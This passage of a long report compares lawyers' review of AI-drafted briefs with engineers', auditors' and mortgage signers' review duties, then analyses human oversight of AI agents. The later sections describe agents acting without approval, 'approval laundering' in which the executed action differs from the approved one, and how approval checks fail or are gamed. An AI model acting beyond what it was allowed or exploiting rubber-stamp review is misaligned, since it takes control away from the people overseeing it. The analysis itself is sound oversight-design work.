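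The Second Circuit, which includes New York, goes further and requires bad faith before a judge can sanction a lawyer on the judge's own initiative. In *United States v. Cohen*, lawyer David Schwartz filed a motion citing three fictitious cases that his client, Michael Cohen, had sent him. Schwartz thought another lawyer had found them. The judge saw "extreme carelessness" at most and imposed no sanction. Under this standard, a lawyer who never opens the cases she cites can avoid a fine because she honestly believes they are real.

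Rodriguez wants the rule's drafters to apply an objective standard everywhere, remove the 21-day protection for AI fabrications and let judges compensate opponents more freely. The objective standard would encourage checking the most, because judges would consider what the lawyer should have done before filing. Removing the 21-day protection is harder to justify, since the protection encourages a lawyer to withdraw a bad brief quickly. It would be better to keep it but make the lawyer pay for the work her opponent had already done.

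### Orders that change the next brief

Some judges order lawyers to change how they work. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and create "clear procedures" at her firm to prevent more errors. If those procedures include a check of every citation, they could prevent more bad filings than a $1,500 fine would.

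The Ninth Circuit added a requirement of this kind in *LNU*. For two years, every lawyer at the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI. The signer must also certify that they personally reviewed the filing and that all its citations and quotations refer to existing authority, but not that the cases support the argument. The firm has itself hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief that the unlicensed graduates write, which should catch more misrepresented authorities than the certification will.

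Besides making the lawyer pay for her opponent's wasted time, a judge could require her to attach the marked passage for every authority she cites during the next year. This would place little burden on the court. If marking adds two minutes to each check, a brief with 19 citations would take her about 40 minutes longer.

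## Comparing engineers, auditors and mortgage signers

Marked passages attached to a brief resemble the records auditors must keep for every audit. Engineers, by contrast, are not allowed to approve work they first saw when it was finished. Both professions had to deal with rubber-stamp review long before AI assistants existed. So did American mortgage companies, after an employee of one admitted swearing to thousands of court documents without reading most of their contents.

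### What an engineer's seal certifies

In the United States, a licensed engineer puts a personal seal on the plans for a bridge or building, much as a lawyer signs a brief. The engineer must have been in "responsible charge" of the work, which the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) defines, following a model law written for the states, as direct control and personal supervision of the engineering. The engineer must take part from conception to completion, and either make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing finished drawings does not count as responsible charge if the engineer had no part in the design.

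Engineers use the term "plan stamping" for sealing other people's finished work. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2024) forbids engineers from sealing plans they did not directly control and personally supervise. If a builder offered an engineer $500 to seal finished plans for a car park, sealing them would break the rule even if she read every sheet and found nothing wrong. Lawyers have no equivalent rule, so Jeffrey Goldin, the local counsel in *Lifetime Well*, can properly sign another firm's finished brief as long as he reads the authorities.

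The rule makes sense for drawings because they may show the size of a beam but not the load the designer assumed or the alternatives she rejected. According to training slides from North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT), the engineer must have the authority to change or reject both work in progress and the final work, know the work's limitations, and be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions. Somebody who had only glanced at the finished plans would struggle to answer them.

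A brief is easier to check late, because anyone can look up the sources it cites. A lawyer who first sees a brief the day before filing can still find every fake case in it, but she can't easily tell which cases the drafter left out. Involving her earlier would therefore probably improve the brief's arguments more than the accuracy of its citations.

### An ethics opinion on AI-drafted designs

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, a 2025 opinion from NSPE's ethics board, concerns an environmental engineer who used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to change the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer compared key facts in the report with journal articles but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and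 lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board accepted that the report had stayed under the engineer's direction and control, because the engineer had checked it thoroughly. It still criticised the engineer for putting the client's private information into an open tool and for not citing technical sources. But it found that the engineer had not kept responsible charge of the plans and had acted unethically by sealing them. The client had caught the errors at the review stage, so the finding did not depend on anyone being harmed.

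The board compared AI to an intern. An engineer should set guidelines and constraints before the work begins, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it. Setting guidelines is not enough without the later steps, as Frederic Knaak found in *Nuvola* after giving his AI program real cases to cite.

The opinion is inconsistent on disclosure. The board says in its discussion that the engineer should have disclosed the AI use because it shaped the work so much. But it concludes that engineers have no duty to tell clients about AI use unless their contract requires it, though they should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role.

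Some states also require evidence of supervision. New Jersey's rule, *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1*, requires engineers to keep the records reasonably necessary to show that they supervised regularly and effectively. The North Carolina board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) hold engineers fully responsible no matter how much AI helped, and call for detailed records, including calculations, drawings, and data inputs and outputs. The inputs and outputs would resemble the saved prompts that Judge Kang asks for, but the calculations are more useful because another engineer can repeat them.

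It is hard to say how well any of this works. According to the NCDOT slides, the state's licensing board can restrict an engineer's practice or require more education or a new examination. But there seem to be no figures on how often engineers seal plans they did not supervise, or on whether the threat of discipline stops them.

### How auditors record a review

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives a public opinion on whether they are fairly stated. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, to regulate the auditors of listed companies. Three of its standards deal with reviewing other people's work.

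AS 1201, the auditing standard on supervision, makes one partner responsible for the whole audit. The partner, or senior staff acting for the partner, must tell junior auditors what to do and why, then review their work. Supervision needs to be closer when the subject is riskier or the staff are less experienced.

AS 1215, on documentation, requires a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow. The file must show what the team did, what evidence it obtained, what it concluded, who did each piece of work, and who reviewed it and when. After a deadline, auditors may not remove anything from the file, and anything they add must include a date, a name and a reason.

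AS 1220 requires a second reviewer from outside the audit team, normally another partner, to evaluate the team's main judgements. The firm cannot let the client use the audit report until this reviewer approves.

For example, a junior auditor visits a warehouse to check that it holds the stock a company claims. She counts some of the pallets and writes down which ones, when, and what she found. Her supervisor reviews and dates the record. The second partner asks why the team accepted the company's value for its oldest stock. A year later, an inspector can follow all of this without relying on anyone's memory. If courts checked briefs at random, marked passages would need a reliable date, which a deadline like the one in AS 1215 could also supply.

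Engineers and auditors differ on who makes a good reviewer. An engineer who has worked on a design from the start knows where it might be weak. The second partner in an audit knows less but has no earlier decision to defend, which Lerner and Tetlock's research suggests is an advantage. This is a good argument for having both kinds of reviewer.

These standards apply whether a person or a program did the work. In June 2025 Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, issued guidance on AI in audits, including how auditors should document its use. Trusting computer output without checking it is already a familiar problem in auditing. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that the most common serious deficiencies at two large firms were in how auditors tested estimates and the data or reports used in their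 own tests. An auditor who bases her tests on a sales report without checking that it is complete makes much the same mistake as a lawyer who trusts an AI assistant's summary of a case.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms with at least 100 listed clients every year, and those with fewer at least every three years. It selects most of the audits it reviews by risk and some at random, and publishes a report on each firm. Part I.A of the report contains the most serious findings, and lists audits where the auditors did not have enough evidence for their opinion when they gave it. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, stresses that such a finding does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. An auditor can therefore fail an inspection over accurate accounts, whereas a lawyer who files an unread brief usually faces no action if the cases it cites turn out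 to be sound.

Ho and Flook report the share of inspected audits with Part I.A findings at the six largest firms, the first four of which are known as the Big Four.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported that the share of inspected audits with faults fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of 66% for audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB inspects under a separate programme. The rates across all audits are probably lower, since inspectors look for risky ones. Even so, auditors often fall short of the standards despite having supervisors, detailed files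 and second reviewers, and knowing that an inspector may come.

The falling rates could mean that inspections have made auditors more careful. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the latest drop. If the earlier trend had continued, the combined Big Four rate would have fallen from 20% to between 14% and 17% in 2025, but it fell to 8%. The post puts the odds of such a drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. The calculation doesn't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget.

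The dates on the reports also look odd. The board gave all the Big Four reports the same date in 2025, but spread the dates over nine weeks in 2026. According to the post, some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, though it acknowledges that this is speculation because the process is secret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

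The PCAOB can also criticise a firm's overall quality control system. It keeps this criticism private for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then, as it did with one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). This gives managers a deadline and a reason to meet it, even if no client has lost money.

### Thousands of affidavits a month

In many American states, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender often proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who claims to know the facts. The Congressional Research Service's *“Robo-Signing” and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes robo-signing as having a few people sign large numbers of these documents.

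Jeffrey Stephan led the team that handled such documents at GMAC Mortgage. On 7 June 2010 Thomas Cox, a lawyer for the Maine homeowner Nicole Bradbury, questioned him under oath. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month and might have signed about 10,000 the previous December. He checked the sums owed against the company's computer system and looked at the borrower's name. He did not read every paragraph or check the attached exhibits, and he agreed that he did not know whether the rest of an affidavit was true. He also did not appear before the notaries who certified his signature.

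Stephan estimated that each affidavit took him five to ten minutes, but he also said about 400 documents came in each day. At five minutes each, they would have taken him more than 33 hours. An eight-hour day would have left 72 seconds per document, which anyone at GMAC who knew the daily total could have calculated.

He had received three days of training, with no written materials. His pay did not depend on volume, and as far as he knew he was following company policy. He kept no log of what he signed. The department's notaries kept one, but it could show only that he had signed a document, not whether he had checked it.

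The deposition was Stephan's third. Six months earlier, in Florida, he had testified that his staff did not verify the information in the affidavits. After the Maine testimony, his employer halted evictions in 23 states, according to ABA Journal's *Ally Employee’s Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges*. Employees of other lenders had given similar accounts. In a deposition that ProPublica collected, Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Several of the sanctioned lawyers trusted their colleagues in the same way.

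### The 2012 settlement

In February 2012, the federal government and 49 state attorneys general reached a $25 billion agreement with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. HUD's *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (2012) lists robo-signing among several abuses the money was meant to address.

The independent monitor, Joseph Smith, attached the terms to *Monitor’s Report Regarding Compliance by Defendant J.P. Morgan Chase Bank, N.A.* (Smith, 2015). Signers needed personal knowledge of what they swore to, which they could gain by reviewing the company's records. They also had to sign by hand, with some exceptions for electronic filing. Servicers had to employ enough people and give them "reasonable time" to verify documents, and could not pay them in ways that encouraged haste. Every quarter,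 employees who had not prepared the affidavits had to compare a statistically valid sample with the underlying records.

The term about time addresses the problem in Stephan's job more directly than the others. A ban on volume pay would not have affected him, and he could have signed 400 documents a day by hand. Under Rule 11, *Noland* and SB 574, lawyers must check their work, but none requires an employer to leave time for it.

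An internal group at each servicer tested the samples, and outside accountants retested part of them. At Chase, the internal group examined 102 affidavits in each of the last two quarters of 2014, and the accountants repeated the test on 50. The bank passed if no more than 5% had errors. Because the sample was small, Chase could have passed one test by luck, but passing two that way was much less likely. If 8% of all its affidavits had been defective, it would have passed one test about 17% of the time and two in a row about 3% of the time.

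Internal testers can also be wrong. The monitor lost confidence in the internal group at another servicer, Ocwen, after an employee reported faults in the group's work. His team retested nine measures for early 2014 and found that Ocwen had failed one it had reported as a pass, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Ocwen Lacking in One Loan Mod Metric as Per National Servicing Settlement*. That measure concerned notices to borrowers about missing documents, not affidavits, but the internal group tested both.

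The outside tests required 270 professionals and about 97,000 hours for two quarters at five servicers, according to the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight (2013), though affidavits were only a small part of what they tested. A servicer that failed a measure had to correct the cause. If it failed again soon afterwards, it risked a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $5 million for repeated failures on certain measures.

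Bank of America, Chase, Citi, Ditech and Wells Fargo passed every test they took in the third quarter of 2015, as Smith (2016) reported in *Original Servicers’ Final Compliance Update*. The results show that most of the affidavits were accurate by then, but they don't show how much the settlement had improved them, because nobody had run the same tests before 2012. After that quarter, these five no longer had to meet the settlement's servicing standards, but Ocwen and another servicer, SunTrust, still had to meet them under separate settlements.

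### Where lawyers differ

The table compares the legal profession with the other three groups.

| Group | Must the reviewer take part before the work is finished? | Does the check leave a record? | Do outsiders inspect it when nothing has gone wrong? | Can empty approval bring a penalty without proof of harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | Yes, under some states' rules | Not routinely | Yes |
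| Auditors | The lead partner must, but the second reviewer must not | Yes | Yes | Yes, including public criticism |
| Mortgage signers, 2012–2015 | No | Yes, for the tested samples | Yes | Yes, after repeated failures |
| Lawyers | No | Usually not | No | Yes, but usually only after someone finds an error |

Lawyers are closest to the others on the last point. In *Johnson*, Judge Manasco punished three lawyers although real cases supported the same legal arguments, so courts can punish lawyers for a fake citation without proof that it changed anything. There must still be a fake citation before they act, and even in *Del Biaggio* the court considered the lawyer's plan to rely on his paralegal only because fictitious quotations had got through.

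The most important difference is whether outsiders inspect the work. An auditor's file would be much less useful if nobody outside the firm read it, and inspectors could do little without it. Engineers in New Jersey have to keep records of their supervision, but unless somebody asks for them, a careless engineer can seal plans for years without trouble. GMAC had no record of what Stephan had checked and no outside inspector. His practice was discovered because one homeowner's lawyer questioned him.

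The two obvious objections to inspecting lawyers, cost and confidentiality, are weaker for citations than for audits or mortgages. If a court or bar authority picked 1,000 briefs a year with 19 citations each, and an inspector needed two minutes to read each marked passage, inspectors would spend about 630 hours a year on the work. The briefs are normally public and the passages come from published decisions, so inspectors would rarely need to see anything confidential. The inspection would not show whether the lawyer had supervised the drafting or had missed a case she should have cited. To judge that, an inspector would need to see her research, which is more likely to contain her client's secrets.

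## Designing human review of AI agents and testing it

Someone has to review an AI agent's work while it is in progress, because an agent carries out several steps without a prompt for each and may email a client and enter a court deadline before anyone has read either. A filed brief can be reviewed more slowly because its text no longer changes. In 2026 the state bars of Oregon, Alabama and California all published advice on reviewing agents' work in progress, and each based the duty on something different.

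### Assistant, tool or outside service

The ABA's text of Rule 5.3, on supervising nonlawyers, refers to a "person", a word that fits a paralegal better than a software program. The Alabama State Bar's Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), nevertheless describes AI as "best understood ethically as a non-lawyer assistant".

The Alabama State Bar advises lawyers to define in writing what an AI agent may do alone, to audit its activity logs, and to have a documented human review before it takes any action in a client's matter. Its example of an agent is a program that notices a new file, drafts a discovery response, emails it to the client, enters the filing deadline and updates the firm's records, all without a lawyer's input.

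Oregon's Formal Opinion 2026-208, *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026), concerns programs that talk to potential clients on a firm's website. It applies Rule 5.3 to the company that supplies the program. NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* points out that the lawyer therefore supervises the provider, and that the agent itself does not count as an assistant. Supervising a provider may include checking its references, security policies and hiring practices, but these checks would not show what the agent wrote to potential clients.

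The Oregon State Bar seems to have seen this problem. Its opinion describes an agent that tries to sign up a client by sending an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. The recipient might reasonably believe she now has a lawyer. The opinion therefore calls it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for an agent's autonomous actions, and tells lawyers to review everything a chatbot writes to people.

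The State Bar of California says in a footnote to its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". The more autonomy a system has, the more oversight the lawyer must provide. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents, communicate with a court or make representations on their behalf.

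The choice of rule matters most when a lawyer supervised well and the agent still did harm. If a well-supervised paralegal emails a client's file to the wrong person, the lawyer has probably not broken Rule 5.3. If an agent sends the same email and is considered only a tool, the email is arguably the lawyer's own act. A lawyer whose agent has done harm would therefore prefer to call it an assistant. California's approach avoids this question because the duty of competence covers a lawyer's use of a program whether or not it resembles a paralegal.

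### Whether California's draft rules omit agents

In an August 2025 letter, the California Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider adding guidance on agents to the comments on its conduct rules (letter reprinted in Mohebbi and Brewer, *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, 2026). The bar put that guidance in a separate document instead. Joe Stephens, of the legal technology company Steno, objects in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (2026) that the term "agentic AI" appears nowhere in the draft comments.

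Stephens's main complaint is about when a lawyer has to verify an agent's work. Suppose an agent finds the gaps in an opponent's brief, researches the answers and drafts a response. A lawyer who checks only the final draft may miss errors in the earlier steps, but if she retraces every step, she does the work again and gains nothing from the agent. Stephens also asks who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight.

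Stephens appears to quote the first draft of the comment on competence. The State Bar of California's second draft includes a duty to exercise judgment about "all aspects" of the technology's use, but it also leaves unclear whether a lawyer must retrace the steps.

For a brief, the problem is smaller than Stephens suggests, because a lawyer can open each case at the end and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it, however the agent found it. Reviewing the end product does not work for actions, because the agent's emails have already gone out by the time the overnight run produces its summary. Mohebbi and Brewer write that the rules may need further amendment if AI raises problems the existing ones do not adequately address. An agent that acts before anyone can check its work seems to be such a problem, and the draft comments would be clearer if they adopted the guidance's ban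 on autonomous filing.

### Where an agent differs from a junior lawyer

Alabama's bar tells lawyers to treat an AI draft like a first draft from a first-year associate. That is good advice for drafts but less helpful for agents that take actions.

Associates can lose their licences, and after her public admonishment in *Hill*, Katherine Cervantes has good reason to open the cases she cites next time. A judge cannot admonish an AI agent. The research on accountability also involved people who expected to justify their decisions to someone. An agent can justify its work when asked, but a fluent explanation is poor evidence that the work is correct, as Steven Schwartz discovered in *Mata*.

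An agent can also produce more work than an associate. An associate might send ten letters on a busy day, and her supervisor would notice if she sent 100. An agent can easily produce 100, and copies of it working on 50 matters can make the same mistake in all of them. The agent's supervisor may be the only person in the process who can be embarrassed, fined or suspended.

An agent has one advantage over a human associate as a subordinate, which is that it can readily log every document it opens and every message it sends. The log helps only if somebody reads it and the software writes it automatically, instead of relying on the agent's own account.

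### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known general rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that rank job applicants, and would not normally cover an agent that writes a law firm's letters. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. As in California's guidance, the oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.

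The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum work is exempt where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

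Awareness is a weak remedy for automation bias. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could err but still followed its wrong instructions. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on this provision, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer might buy a well-designed system and then have one person review 400 of its decisions a day. Article 14 sets no minimum time for a review and no share of errors that the reviewer must find.

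The requirement that two people confirm a match *separately* is more useful, because a second officer who sees the first one's approval may sign without checking, as several lawyers in the fake-citation cases did.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The timeline lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

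### Oversight that protects the system

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, argues that rules like this can do harm. He surveyed 41 such policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found two faults. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. They also make a questionable algorithm easier to adopt, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision.

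Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. Agencies could still use human reviewers, but having them would no longer be enough to justify using an algorithm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person closest to a highly automated system, such as this reviewer, can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. The pilots took much of the blame, although years of automated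 flying had given them little practice flying manually.

Most of the sanctioned lawyers do not fit Elish's description. LoDuca, for example, could have looked up the cases cited in *Mata*. It much better fits a reviewer who must approve an agent's action every minute or two from a screen that does not show what the action will do. Punishing her would give her a reason to be careful but no way to be, and it would give her employer no reason to change the screen.

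### How often people approve an agent's requests

Most published figures on approval come from coding agents, which write and run software. Many of these agents use a human-in-the-loop design, in which a person must approve an AI system's output or action before it takes effect. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of its coding agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

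A 97% approval rate could come from careful reviewers, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only 1% were dangerous. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one request in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

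The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the beginning, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to replace most requests with an automated check. But even if ordinary users rejected such commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

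Some approval requests tell the user too little to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31, including a few of the 80, the request was too uninformative to judge. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

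Another approach is to ask people to set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. In a simulated day, each person supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some decided whether to approve each action separately. Others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

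The people with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than those who approved every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them. In this group, 148 excessive actions went through, and a person had approved 133 of them at the time.

Judging from Yan's numbers, people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, and the requests described actions in ordinary language. Those differences may explain some of the gap, although the two experiments are too different for a strict comparison.

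Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked the agent's work varied with their trust in it, the importance of the task and the time they had. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting people refuse a single action without rejecting the agent's whole approach, and the reverse.

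Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned where to look for problems. But interrupting only works if somebody is watching and the damage can still be avoided.

More output also leaves less time to review each piece. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopt its automated check produce about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of proposed code changes. If the same colleagues review them in the same hours, the time for each falls by a fifth. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests written partly by AI received fewer comments and reviews than those written by people alone, and were accepted faster. The changes may have been simpler, but we would also expect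 this result if reviewers were overstretched.

### One reviewer and 200 actions

Suppose a small law firm's agent takes 200 actions a day, and one associate reviews them. If she had to approve every action and did nothing else for eight hours, she would have 2.4 minutes for each. Most actions need less time and a few need much more, so the firm should divide her time according to how much harm an error could do and whether anyone could undo it. The numbers below are invented.

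| Kind of action | Number a day | When she reviews it | Evidence she sees | Her time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching, reading and drafting inside one client's file | 140 | Afterwards, 6 at random | Automatic log of documents opened | 12 minutes |
| Changes to the firm's records that anyone can undo | 36 | Afterwards, 6 at random | The record before and after | 18 minutes |
| Messages to outsiders, and court deadlines | 18 | Before each one | Exact text and recipient, with a marked source for each fact | 108 minutes |
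| Payments, deletions and court papers | 6 | Before each one | The whole document, with marked authorities, or the invoice and the client's consent | 120 minutes |

This adds up to 258 minutes, or a little over four hours. If she spread that time evenly over all 200 actions, she would have 77 seconds for each, close to the 72 that Jeffrey Stephan had for an affidavit. By concentrating on 24 actions, she has six minutes for a letter and 20 for a payment or a short court paper.

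Court deadlines are in the third group, even though anybody can edit a calendar, because the mistake can't be corrected once the date has passed. A full brief can take over three hours to check, so 20 minutes is far too little. On that day the firm would need a second reviewer or would have to delay the letters. If nobody answers a request, the agent must not proceed, because otherwise the least review would happen on the reviewer's busiest days.

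Alabama's bar advises human review before the agent takes *any* action, but actions in the first two groups would not be reviewed individually. The firm could instead have the associate approve a written plan each morning that lists the clients, the tasks and the limits. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people may think harder about plans than about single requests, though they may reject plans partly as a matter of taste. Reading the plan might add another 20 minutes.

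A reviewer who approves actions one by one can also miss a problem created by several actions together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The agent might read a confidential note about the lowest settlement the client would accept, copy the figure into a draft, and then ask to email the draft to the other side. The first two steps are harmless, and the email looks like an ordinary offer. The associate could spot the problem only if the screen showed her that the figure came from a confidential note.

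The software must then send exactly the text she approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research by Wang on "approval laundering", in which the action a person approves differs from the one the system carries out. If the agent changes even one sentence after her approval, it should have to ask again.

The firm also needs to decide in advance who is responsible for which errors. The associate should answer for an error that the evidence in front of her would have revealed in the time she had. The managing partner should answer for the list of actions, the evidence she is shown and the number of requests she receives. If he doubles the agent's workload without adding a reviewer, the next wrong letter is mostly his failure. Courts and clients can still hold both lawyers to their ordinary duties, but this division keeps the associate from becoming a "moral crumple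 zone" inside the firm, blamed for failures she had little control over. It works only if she can refuse a request, or stop the agent altogether, without having to justify the delay to a colleague.

### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The partner still doesn't know whether the associate compares the letters with their sources or just approves them. He can find out by planting errors in some of the letters. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

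The firm could add one false request a day to the 24 that need approval. For example, a letter might give the wrong meeting date while the marked source shows the right one. The software must block the letter even if the associate approves it. Anthropic's vendor took a similar precaution by changing only the text on the testers' screens and never running a dangerous command. The firm should tell the associate that it plants errors, but not when. Telling her is fairer, and expecting a test gives her a reason to open the source.

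Suppose she catches 15 of 20 planted errors in the first month. Her catch rate is 75%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 89%. If her rate is the same after five months and 100 planted errors, the interval narrows to 66% to 82%. Even if she caught all 20 in the first month, her true miss rate could still be about one error in seven.

The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors she lets through. If she catches a share c of errors and refuses R requests that really are wrong, the number that she misses is about

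R × (1 − c) / c

If she refused 30 requests that were actually wrong in that first month, a catch rate of 75% implies that ten others got through. The interval for that rate gives a range of about four to 27, so the partner should not rely on the figure of ten after only a month.

This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' participants caught far more of the simple slips than of the errors that required expertise. A partner who plants only wrong dates could measure a catch rate of 80% while reviewers miss most misrepresented cases. He should plant both kinds and score them separately, although that makes each score less certain. Past mistakes from the firm's own files would be the most realistic errors to plant.

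Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors. If the false letters always arrive at ten o'clock or concern clients nobody has heard of, the associate can catch every one without opening a source. She can also catch them all by refusing every request, so the partner has to count the sound requests she refuses. The partner can cheat by planting obvious errors to impress a court or an insurer, so somebody outside the firm should choose at least some of the errors.

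### Checking the time and the approvals

The software can also record how long each review takes. To set a minimum, the partner could ask a careful colleague to check several letters as fast as she can without missing anything. If she needs at least 60 seconds to open and read four marked sources, an eight-second approval of a similar letter suggests that the associate did not check it. The partner should ask the associate before concluding that, because the associate may have read the draft earlier that day.

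A long review time proves much less. She may have left the letter on her screen while she answered the telephone, and she will do so if the firm starts to reward slow approvals. A record of which sources she opened is somewhat harder to fake, but she can click on all four without reading them.

A second lawyer could recheck ten of the associate's decisions each week, including some refusals, without knowing what she decided. This could reveal kinds of error that nobody expected, which planted errors and timing will not.

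| Test | What it can miss | How somebody can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant | Recognise the plants, refuse everything, or plant easy ones |
| Review time | Slow reading without any comparison | Leave the request open |
| Approval rate | Careless approval of an agent that seldom errs | Refuse a few harmless requests |
| Second lawyer's recheck | Errors that both lawyers overlook | Find out the first decision and copy it |

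The partner should compare the reviewer's results early and late in the day. If her catch rate falls after the fifteenth request, the solution is probably fewer requests or a second reviewer. Punishing her for each planted error she misses would encourage her to refuse anything doubtful, and clients would wait longer for their letters.

The partner also needs to decide beforehand what result would be good enough. The agent prepares a total of six payments, deletions and court papers a day, or 1,500 in a year of 250 working days. If 1% are wrong, there are 15 errors, and a reviewer who catches 75% of them lets about four through. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would let about 13 through. If the partner would not accept four errors a year, and neither more time nor better evidence raises the catch rate, the firm should stop giving those tasks to the agent.
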